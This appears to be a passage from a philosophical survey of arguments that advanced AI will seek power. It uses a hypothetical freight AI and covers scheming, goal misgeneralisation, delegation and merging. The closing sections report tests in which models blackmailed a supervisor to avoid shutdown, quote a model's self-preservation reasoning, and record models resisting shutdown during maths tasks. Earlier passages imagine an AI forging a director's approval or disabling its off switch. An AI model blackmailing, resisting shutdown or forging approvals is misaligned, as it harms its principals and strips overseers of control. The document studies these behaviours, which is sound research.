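Some theorists expect advanced AI to reach the bottom row of the table, because anything less would cost it money. Suppose the freight AI prefers a depot in Leeds to one in Hull, Hull to Derby, and Derby to Leeds, and will pay £1,000 to swap any depot for one it prefers. It starts with Leeds. A property dealer offers it Derby, then Hull, then Leeds again, and it pays each time. It ends up with the depot it started with and £3,000 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

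Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to defend the four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet if we are to represent it as maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: it can rank any two options, if only as equal, unlike Thornley's shutdownable agents.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
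- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

The coherence argument is that an agent which breaks any of these conditions is open to a sure loss, that sufficiently advanced AI will not accept sure losses, and that it will therefore maximise expected utility. Training might remove this vulnerability, or the AI might notice and correct it.

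Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem establishes this. The four conditions come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the one needed for completeness is probably false.

Suppose the freight AI can't rank Leeds against Bristol, and a month's free rent in Leeds would not settle the matter. It can take the Leeds depot with the free month now, or wait and choose between Bristol and Leeds without the free month. If it waits and then takes Leeds, it loses a month's free rent and gains nothing. It can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having turned down Leeds with the free month, it will not accept Leeds without it, so it takes Bristol. This doesn't go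 against its preferences, because it never preferred either Leeds lease to Bristol, and those preferences remain incomplete.

Thornley shows that this works in general if the agent's preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option only if one at least as acceptable will be available later, so the policy always leaves it something to choose. The policy would not help the AI that kept changing depots, because that AI prefers some other depot to whichever one it holds. But Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so the case for expected utility depends heavily on establishing completeness first.

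A critic can fairly answer that, over a single history of choices, the policy still makes the agent look like a maximiser. Once the AI has passed over Leeds for Bristol, it behaves as though Bristol were worth at least as much as Leeds with free rent. But these apparent values depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so nobody could have used them beforehand to predict, say, that the AI would give something up to avoid shutdown.

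Bales doubts a different step, that developers or the AI itself would remove every such weakness. Company boards face constant commercial pressure, yet many still decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle. Suppose a board has three directors. One ranks debt repayment first, then new depots, then dividends. The second ranks depots first, then dividends, then debt repayment, and the third ranks dividends first, then debt repayment, then depots. The board then prefers depots to dividends, dividends to debt repayment, and debt repayment to depots, each by two votes to one. Boards survive this, presumably because outsiders can rarely exploit it or because voting has other advantages. Perfect consistency also takes a great deal of computation, and it doesn't protect against ordinary fraud and threats. Bales expects training to push AI towards consistency mainly in situations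 where exploitation is a real danger.

Even if advanced AI did maximise expected utility, we could not predict its behaviour from that alone, because, as Bales points out, every possible course of action maximises some utility function. We could say that the AI that bought back its own depot valued Derby on Monday, Hull on Tuesday and Leeds on Wednesday, and paid £3,000 to get exactly what it wanted. To predict what an AI will do, we also need to know something about what it values, and the coherence argument was supposed to make that unnecessary.

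### What long tasks teach

A more practical argument for goal-directedness is that customers will pay for AI that gets results despite setbacks. Bensinger and colleagues hold that superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour, which is plausible without any appeal to money pumps. Suppose the board asks its AI to open twelve depots in two years. A landlord pulls out, a council refuses permission and a builder goes bankrupt. Nobody could have written instructions for all of this in advance. If developers reward the AI when depots open, they reinforce whatever gets depots open despite such setbacks, including noticing that a plan has gone wrong and trying another. A system with those habits acts as if it had a goal, whether or not anything inside it resembles a human desire.

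This is convincing about behaviour within a task, but the goal might not outlast the task. The AI might stop pursuing depots as soon as the board closed the project, much as an employee moves to another department. Even so, two years is long enough for a conflict with the board.

A system can also contain an explicit objective without pursuing it resourcefully. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. If it asked for more plans, it would tend to find ones that fool the estimator, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. It would not start blackmailing the administrators into cancelling surgery. This is a good reason not to infer a scheming agent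 just because a system runs a search. However, the hospital system never finds out whether its plans worked. An AI that developers train on finished results, such as working depots, gets no reward for a plan that only looks good on paper, provided they check the results properly.

Companies could perhaps get the same work done without long-term agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems, some superhuman, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One would design depots, another would draft leases and a third would check the drafts. Such services would even do the research into better AI. None would need a goal that extended beyond its own job, so none would have much to gain by controlling the board.

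Drexler's model is a good answer to the claim that great ability requires a single agent with long-term goals. Whether companies will organise their AI this way depends on cost, because someone has to spend time deciding which service to use next and what to do when results conflict. If a company gives this job to an AI to save time, it again has an agent with long-term goals, and that agent now directs very capable services.

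### How training can produce the wrong goal

*Reward misspecification* occurs when the score developers use in training does not match what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts by camera. It learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A board that judges its AI by a report the AI writes could be misled in the same way.

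*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the score is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect apples in a simple world full of monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields. Training had rewarded a useful means along with the end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this disturbing because power is a useful means to so many ends, and an agent that treats means as ends might come to pursue power for its own sake. Gallow's objections would not apply to such an agent, because it would not seek power as a means to anything.

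Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that developers may miss some, but doubts that they will grow into catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. Misspecification was worst when engineers had to reduce a goal to a formula, and advanced AI may not need to be given its goals that way. As systems train on a wider range of situations, Thorstad expects their goals to misgeneralise in fewer ways and less often, as happens with people.

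Most of the agents in the known cases could not have caused a catastrophe whatever they wanted, so the fact that those cases were very far from catastrophic is little evidence about agents that could. A much smaller flaw than indifference to humanity could also lead an AI to seek control over its principals. When the freight AI was considering whether to forge a director's approval, halving its dislike of overriding the board was enough to change its decision from asking to forging. An error of that size in a single value would be hard to notice while the AI had no good opportunity to act on it.

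### Understanding an aim and being moved by it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents make large errors much less likely. They start with Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk if people build AI with general human-level ability. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that systems unlikely to seek power would be much harder to build than systems that might. If they were harder to build, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that some systems would seek power, then a 40% chance that this would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents should lower this roughly tenfold. For example, changing the first three figures to 15%, 50% and 15% would reduce the total to about 1%.

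Their reasons correspond to the failures above. The owner of a language agent states the goal in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate it into a score. A language model can also distinguish an apple from a shield, and identify which is a means to the other, even if the two have always appeared together. The agent's goals and plans are written in text that people can read. As a further precaution, its owners could run ten copies of the model and let the agent act only when all ten produce the same plan.

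This is a strong case that language agents will understand what their principals mean, but it doesn't show that they will act on it. A fraudster may understand a customer's wishes better than the customer's bank does, and use that understanding to steal the customer's savings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, which explained how to steal without getting caught. OpenAI had meant it to give helpful answers to harmless questions. Nothing suggests that it failed to understand what stealing was, but it seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the question was harmless.

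A sentence in a file directs an agent only because the underlying model was trained to act on such sentences. That training relies partly on reward, so misspecification and misgeneralisation can also affect how the model follows instructions. For example, models trained on human approval tend to give answers that match users' apparent views. If the freight AI has this habit, an instruction in its file to report honestly to the board may not be enough to make it do so.

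An AI's understanding still removes one source of error, because an AI can't care about the board's authority unless it can represent that authority. The agent that collected shields probably had no concept of what its designers wanted, so training could not have made it care about that. Training might make a language model care, because it does have the concept.

The advantage of readable plans may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent built on such models could keep orderly files that leave out the reasoning that determined its actions.

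### Counting the goals that fit the training

Another argument for Divergence is that many goals would make an AI perform well in training, and its developers want only a few of them, so it will probably end up with one of the others. This argument counts goals that fit the training, whereas Turner and colleagues count permutations of a reward function. Carlsmith discusses a version about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an AI that behaves well for the right reasons needs a fairly specific one.

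Belrose and Pope reply with the addition example that Turner borrowed, where the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will fail on new sums. Such failures are possible, since researchers in one experiment deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The settings of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. But ordinary training produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples, so its result was clearly not a random draw from the networks that fit the training examples.

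It isn't clear what picking a goal at random would mean. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, compares the problem to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4. Just as the answer depends on how we choose the line, the share of possible goals that are friendly to people depends on how we describe the possibilities, and nobody knows which description matches what training does.

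Defenders have two good replies. One, raised in the discussion of Turner's post, is to count a network's parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks will generalise. It doesn't predict that they will generalise as their developers wish, because the simplest goal that fits may be the wrong one, as it was in CoinRun.

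The other reply concerns an AI that knows it is in training and plans beyond it. Almost any long-term goal would give such an AI a reason to behave well during training, so its developers could infer very little about its goal from its good behaviour. A network that adds numbers has no such reason to give right answers, so the comparison with it is limited. But this reply assumes that the AI can plan very well and already has a goal that extends beyond training. Pretending also takes extra computation, so training that favours efficient thinking might discourage it.

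Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too low. Refuting an argument that scheming is likely doesn't show that its probability is tiny, and their positive evidence, such as the tendency of networks to avoid sharp changes in behaviour, is indirect. Experiments on misgeneralisation suggest a less extreme estimate. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal. In a similar maze game, however, agents still headed for the corner where the cheese had usually been, even when researchers had sometimes put it elsewhere during training.

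*Counting arguments in AI safety* concedes that counting provides some evidence, but argues that it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train AI. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to make training produce respect for human control as often as evolution produces legs.

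### How far trained values carry over

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that they rely on an analogy with natural selection instead of giving evidence that present methods produce AI with alien preferences. Evidence from real models has accumulated since 2025 and is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned. If asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection, Hubinger would find the choice close and probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future models.

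One reason to separate the two is that developers can't safely test the situations that matter most. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI really could go rogue and succeed. Developers can train an AI to follow instructions where disobedience would do no harm, but they then have to make that behaviour carry over to situations where disobedience would do harm. If the freight AI obeys in all of 10,000 tests, the board can be 95% confident that it would disobey in fewer than about three in 10,000 situations of the same kind. The calculation doesn't apply to a different kind of situation, such as the first time the AI could empty the company's accounts without anybody noticing.

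In 2026 OpenAI found that good behaviour can spread well beyond the cases used to teach it. Researchers there rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios, and the model also improved on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on about 51,000 sampled answers. It improved in subject areas left out of the training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

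In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment of Anthropic's own experience, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment carries a good deal of weight because Anthropic has worked hard on the problem and can look inside its own models. It also counts against Thorstad's expectation that misgeneralisation will decline as systems become more capable and see more of the world.

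Poor generalisation supports Divergence, but it also makes a stable long-term goal less likely. If what an AI learns in one setting barely affects its behaviour in others, an AI that has learned to guard its position when negotiating with suppliers may not do so with the board. A bid for control requires the AI's persistence to generalise well and its respect for the board to generalise badly. That combination is quite possible, because the AI gets much more practice at persistence. The freight AI would work at getting depots open every day, but in training it might meet only a handful of occasions when it could have got its way against the board and had to learn not to.

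## Losing control by delegation or by merging with AI

Principals can lose control of an AI even if it cares only about its present task and so has no reason to seize control from them. *Control Inversion*, which is the source of the five properties of control, argues that AI will absorb more power from people as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. Whoever first built a superintelligent AI would then control it only briefly, if at all.

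Aguirre has three arguments, which rest on different assumptions. One is that control is adversarial, putting people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that they would lose regardless of the restrictions they started with. This argument depends on instrumental convergence, or at least on an AI with goals it will defend. If the freight AI dropped a plan as soon as the board objected, the board would have no opponent, however clever the AI was.

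Another argument, from Aguirre, is that even a perfectly aligned AI would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that their control over it would be either impossible or meaningless. This argument does not depend on instrumental convergence, because it assumes the AI already shares its principals' goals.

The remaining argument is that three conditions in which companies develop AI would undermine strong safeguards: races between developers, economic pressure to delegate, and AI that can spread by itself. The first two require only human motives, but AI would spread by itself only if it had a motive of its own or a person set it going.

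Aguirre grants that engineers may be able to build controlled superintelligence by mathematically proving their systems' properties and expanding the systems' abilities slowly. Doing so would mean reversing nearly all current priorities.

### A chief executive at one fiftieth of the speed

Aguirre illustrates the problem with a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her fast-growing company. The company waits about two days while she thinks about a proposal for an hour, and she misses nearly 17 days when she sleeps for eight hours. Clark, who finds the analogy quite persuasive, describes how her well-meaning staff can't wait for her, so they find bureaucratic ways around her and transfer as much authority as possible to themselves.

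Suppose the company produces 20 decisions a day that would normally go to her, and each takes her 15 minutes. At normal speed, they take her five hours. At one fiftieth of that speed, 1,000 decisions arrive during each of her working days, and she has time for 32 of them. The other 97% must wait or go to somebody else.

The delay is a bigger problem than the number of decisions. The head of any large company sees only a tiny fraction of what the staff decide, and she could hire help: about 32 people as slow as she is could get through all 1,000. But extra people don't shorten the delay. If she leaves the office at five and discovers a mistake at nine the next morning, the company has been making it for the equivalent of 33 days. Her power to override decisions and stop the company in an emergency therefore suffers most.

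Aguirre's version of the case also includes diverging goals, which make the woman's position worse, but even without them she would be in charge of very little. In an interactive version of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre takes this further by asking the reader to imagine being a new AI that is as capable as a person at everything and loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and it can answer one question a week. The AI has to make most of the judgements itself, so it is hard to maintain that the fern is in control.

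The fern is not obviously worse off, though. If the notes were good and the AI follows them, the fern gets its water and light. Whether the loss of control matters depends on what happens when the notes are wrong, and on whether the fern had a good reason to want a say.

### Why each handover makes sense

Competition may lead a company's board to give its AI a great deal of authority, even though the board could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that keeps strict human oversight is likely to be slower and more expensive than its rivals, perhaps too much so to compete. The board could therefore hand over authority without the AI scheming or grabbing power.

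A simple model shows how handovers that each make sense can add up to a bad result. Suppose a freight company saves £1.2 million a year for every task it hands to AI. Its directors value the control they give up at £0.5 million for the first task, £1 million for the second, £1.5 million for the third and so on. The value rises because each handover makes the remaining tasks harder to supervise. With no competitors, they would hand over only two tasks, since the control they would lose with the third is worth more to them than the saving.

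Suppose the company also has rivals, and being one task ahead of them wins £3 million of business while being one task behind loses the same amount. Each handover is then worth £4.2 million to a company, so the directors hand over eight tasks, the last of which costs them £4 million in lost control. Their rivals do the same, so nobody gains any business. Each company has saved £9.6 million and given up control worth £18 million. Had they all stopped at two tasks, each would have been £0.9 million better off than at the start instead of £8.4 million worse off. The model leaves out any gain to customers from lower prices.

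Handovers are also hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to train them. If the freight company stops training route planners two years before the AI is good enough to replace them, the directors will have fewer planners to fall back on when they decide whether to hand over the work.

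Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that can rely on oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position.

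One obvious remedy is for a government to tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but this may move the problem elsewhere, because citizens who had once financed the state would then depend on it. Wages may also be a poor warning, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The argument is much stronger for relative disempowerment. For absolute disempowerment to happen, people would have to lose nearly all their income from property as well as work, and fail to use whatever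 political power they still had.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. This matters because people keep some bargaining power as long as anything important depends on them. If AI could do only 95% of a freight company's work, the few people who did the rest could stop the company by refusing to work.

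### Whether institutions can set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast its effects arrive. They favour institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right about the pace, people should have time to decide which powers to keep.

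Their view suggests a flaw in the case of the slow chief executive. A company can't run 50 times faster than its chief executive if it has to deal with builders, courts and customers who move at her speed. Suppose a new depot takes 100 weeks, 20 for planning and 80 for building and waiting for permission. An AI that plans 50 times faster finishes the plan in two working days, but the depot still takes just over 80 weeks. The company as a whole is about 1.2 times faster, and the chief executive has plenty of time to study the plan before the depot is built.

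That is a strong reply for a freight company, because better software does not make lorries drive faster. It is weaker for work done entirely on computers, such as setting prices, writing software or doing AI research. The slow parts may speed up too. If 40 of the 80 weeks are spent waiting for decisions from councils, banks and suppliers, and they also hand those decisions to AI, the depot would take about 41 weeks. Each organisation would then have removed a delay that gave the others time to think.

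Institutions can also keep authority over fast systems by making rules in advance. American stock exchanges, where computers trade far faster than anyone can follow, halt all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% early enough in the day. Nobody has to understand the individual trades for this rule to work. The slow chief executive could also set a rule requiring her approval for the most important 1% of decisions, which would take only two and a half hours of her day.

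She would still rely on the company to tell her which decisions belonged in the 1% and to summarise them accurately. A staff that merely wanted to get on with its work might divide one large decision into ten small ones. Rules of this kind work better when the trigger is something outsiders can measure, such as a share index or a sum of money, than when it is a word like "important".

A single company that adopts such rules may lose business to rivals that don't. But in the model with eight handovers, a law limiting every company to two would leave them all better off, so their directors might well support it. Institutional reform could therefore remove much of the pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues, at least within one country. It would help less with the difficulty of judging work that people don't understand, which remains even when the work arrives slowly.

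### A kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that losing control of a very powerful AI would matter even if it treated people well. The title is a reply to Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. The capacity to interfere is enough, even if nobody ever uses it, so an owner who lets a dog run all over the house still dominates it.

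One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with the freedom of those under it only if they can contest and ultimately check it. Citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, but they could not overthrow an AI clever enough to defeat any attempt to limit it. Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us strains these intuitions, but maintains that we would still be subject to its will, since it could harm us if it wanted to.

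This standard is very demanding. In Carlsmith's terms, only option control could meet it. Motivation control never could, because an AI that leaves its off switch alone out of respect for its principals could still disable the switch if it stopped respecting them. By the same standard, most people already live under some domination, since a country's army could usually seize power if enough of its members agreed. People are protected from this because many soldiers would have to agree, whereas a single AI could act without such agreement.

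The philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would leave people less free but denies that this must be bad. In *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University article about this work, Luck describes an agent that gives people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons. Luck argues that if life under such an agent were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. That seems reasonable if people can be sure what kind of agent they have. If they can't, Sparrow's worry is more practical, because they have to decide whether to give up the means of correcting a mistake before they know whether they have made one.

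Bales separates three things that people might lose if AI gained great power:

- *Domination* is being subject to somebody else's illegitimate power. Power over others need not be illegitimate. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit, does not disempower them.
- *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
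- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

Bales thinks it fairly clear that sufficiently capable and widespread AI systems with control of armies and economies could dominate people in Sparrow's sense, so he focuses on whether they would use that power. His paper is about AI that seizes power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this remains speculative.

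The same distinctions help with delegation. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is mostly disenfranchisement, and people could suffer it while living well from day to day. Absolute disempowerment also involves incapacitation. A board that delegates everything to a loyal freight AI has lost its influence over the company, but its directors still live comfortably. Whether the AI dominates them depends on whether they could take their authority back, and they may not know if they can until they try.

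Some people want humanity to hand over control deliberately. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a critical post from December, defines handoverism as the belief that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over our species' future. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied that he or the company does, but Williams doubts the denial. If people chose such a handover freely, it would be delegation on the largest possible scale rather than a seizure of control by the AI, but it would also put those who had opposed it under the AI's power.

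### Joining brains, firms and goals

Merging with AI is supposed to avoid the choice between controlling AI and submitting to it. "Merging" can mean at least three things: connecting brains to computers, mixing human and machine decisions within an organisation until nobody can tell them apart, or blending the goals of people and AI.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with AI was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for people and AI to form a single team. Altman thought the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media affects how they feel. He wrote that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just close friendship with a chatbot.

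Elon Musk argues for merging with AI on the grounds that people already depend on their phones but can get information out of their heads only as fast as they can talk or type. Musk co-founded Neuralink to build brain implants that would speed this up and eventually allow a kind of symbiosis with AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts about technology, predicts that tiny devices in the brain will connect it to computers elsewhere and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Kurzweil thinks people would become part of AI, so it would not overtake them.

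A faster channel would help the slow chief executive less than Musk's argument suggests. If she spends five of the 15 minutes for each decision reading and typing, and an implant eliminates those five minutes, she can make 48 of the day's 1,000 decisions instead of 32. To keep up, she would need to think faster, which means the machine would have to do most of the thinking.

One objection to merging is that the faster partner would make the decisions. If a person's intelligence grew a millionfold, the original brain would contribute about a millionth of the total. Musk has answered that the brain's older, emotional parts already direct a much cleverer cortex, so AI could become a further layer that serves both. The cleverest part of a system need not be the part that sets its goals. But the parts of a brain grew together and live or die together, while an implant's software could run elsewhere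 if its user died. A company can also rewrite that software, so the manufacturer might control the faster partner.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive merging with AI. If surgeons replaced somebody's brain bit by bit with computer chips, the result might remember that person's life and still be someone else. Some enthusiasts reply that a person is a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material, but a pattern can be copied, and an original and a copy living at the same time could not both be the same person. Schneider also thinks we don't know whether chips could support consciousness. These objections are strongest against replacing the brain. They don't apply to an implant that only moves a cursor, like the one Neuralink's first patient used in 2024.

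People in a firm could merge with an AI without surgery. A director who forms every business judgement in exchange with an AI may not know which of them reached it, but an outsider could often find out. Suppose the directors and the AI separately decide the same 100 cases and disagree on 40. If the decisions they make together follow the AI in 38 of those 40, the AI is in charge, even if everyone involved feels that they decided jointly. The question of who controls whom would stop making sense only if the directors could no longer form a view without the AI and the AI could not form one without them. *A model of the final phase*, an online post predicting that AI systems will take over more and more of the management of the companies that own them, therefore describes delegation rather than a merger.

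The third meaning is the least developed. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as aligning AI with human needs. If both sides changed their goals, they might end up with goals in common and no reason to fight over control. But the result would look much the same if only people had changed theirs. Bales notes that shaping what people want is a way to exercise power over them. The freight AI might want growth while the board wants safety. If both wanted growth after five years of the AI's monthly reports, their goals would agree completely, but the board would have given up its original goal without noticing the disagreement.

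### What an AI would gain by merging

Altman, Musk and Kurzweil argue that merging would be good for people, but their arguments don't give an AI with an arbitrary goal a reason to want it. Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of convergent goals do not include merging, and neither writer argues that an agent would prefer it to controlling people or cooperating with them. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do, so the post describes AI replacing people, as many of Musk's readers concluded.

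If anything, instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason not to blend its goals with other people's, because blending would dilute the goals it is trying to protect. Bostrom describes an exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Suppose an AI would have a 70% chance of winning a struggle with its principals, and the struggle would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. By fighting, the AI could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total, and its principals could expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Both would do better by adopting a shared goal that gave 65% of the weight to what the AI wants and 35% to what its principals want.

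An enforceable contract with the same split would be just as good for both sides, so the AI would have a reason to merge goals only if no such contract were available. Each side would also have to check that the other had changed its goals, which would be difficult with an AI and even harder with a board of directors. If the AI were 99% sure to win and the struggle would destroy almost nothing, its principals could expect to get only about 1% of what was at stake by fighting, so the AI would have little reason to offer them more.

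The case for merging human brains or firms with AI looks no better from the AI's side. An AI might need people's legal rights, hands and the trust others place in them, but it could get these without merging, by working with people or controlling them. Merging would also slow the AI down by involving a human in every decision.

Merging could still protect an AI from being switched off, just as becoming indispensable to a company could. If a director could not think clearly without an implant, for example, nobody could switch off the AI in it without harming the director. An AI that wanted to keep running might seek such a connection and call it a merger. But it would still make sense to ask who controlled whom, because the AI would have attached itself to its principals to keep them from switching it off.

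## Tests of AI models for blackmail, shutdown resistance and power-seeking

Since 2025, researchers have given language models chances to protect themselves or gain power against their principals' wishes, and have recorded how often the models took them. A high rate does not by itself support the convergence thesis. Suppose a test tells the freight AI that the board will switch it off at five o'clock, and the AI disables the switch. The result would support the thesis only to the extent that it met four conditions:

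- The AI disables the switch because it needs to stay on for some further purpose, such as delivering parcels. An AI that valued survival for its own sake might be just as dangerous, but it would be evidence for a different claim.
- It does the same when its goal is to save fuel or answer complaints, since convergence is about agents with different goals.
- More capable AI does it at least as often, given similar goals and opportunities.
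- The AI is not just doing what the prompt asked.

The last condition is hard to apply because a prompt is also the usual way to give a language model a goal. If the prompt asks for parcels to be delivered on time and the AI decides by itself to disable the switch, the AI has chosen its own means to the goal it was given, as the thesis predicts. If the prompt also hints that the AI should use any means necessary, the test mostly measures obedience to the prompt.

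### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study. As Thorstad describes it, a Claude 4 model had access to a fictional company's emails and could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

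In one version, the model's goal was to serve American interests, but the company's new leaders had different priorities. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model reasoning that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterward. It reasoned that the affair gave it the most effective leverage, and acknowledged that using it could be considered blackmail. The written reasoning follows Bostrom's argument for self-preservation almost exactly, though it may not be a reliable account of why the model acted.

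Other versions of the test removed the conflict of goals and kept only the threat of replacement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that models still blackmailed when the replacement shared their goals. The convergence thesis has trouble explaining this, because a model that cares only about a goal has little reason to object to an equally good successor. The paper suggests that the models had learned to comply as a way of managing threats, and were responding to a threat to themselves. A simpler possibility is that some models doubted that the successor shared their goals. The blackmail would then still be instrumental, but it would be hard to tell real doubts from excuses.

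The same paper notes that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, so we can't dismiss the blackmail as something it did only when it thought nobody would get hurt. However, the researchers sorted its answers by what it had written and did not control what it believed. Whatever led it to write that the scenario was real might also have made it more likely to blackmail.

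### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a much simpler test. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

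These instructions asked the models to finish the problems and gave no reason to accept the shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with it, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its work, its rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they told the model that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

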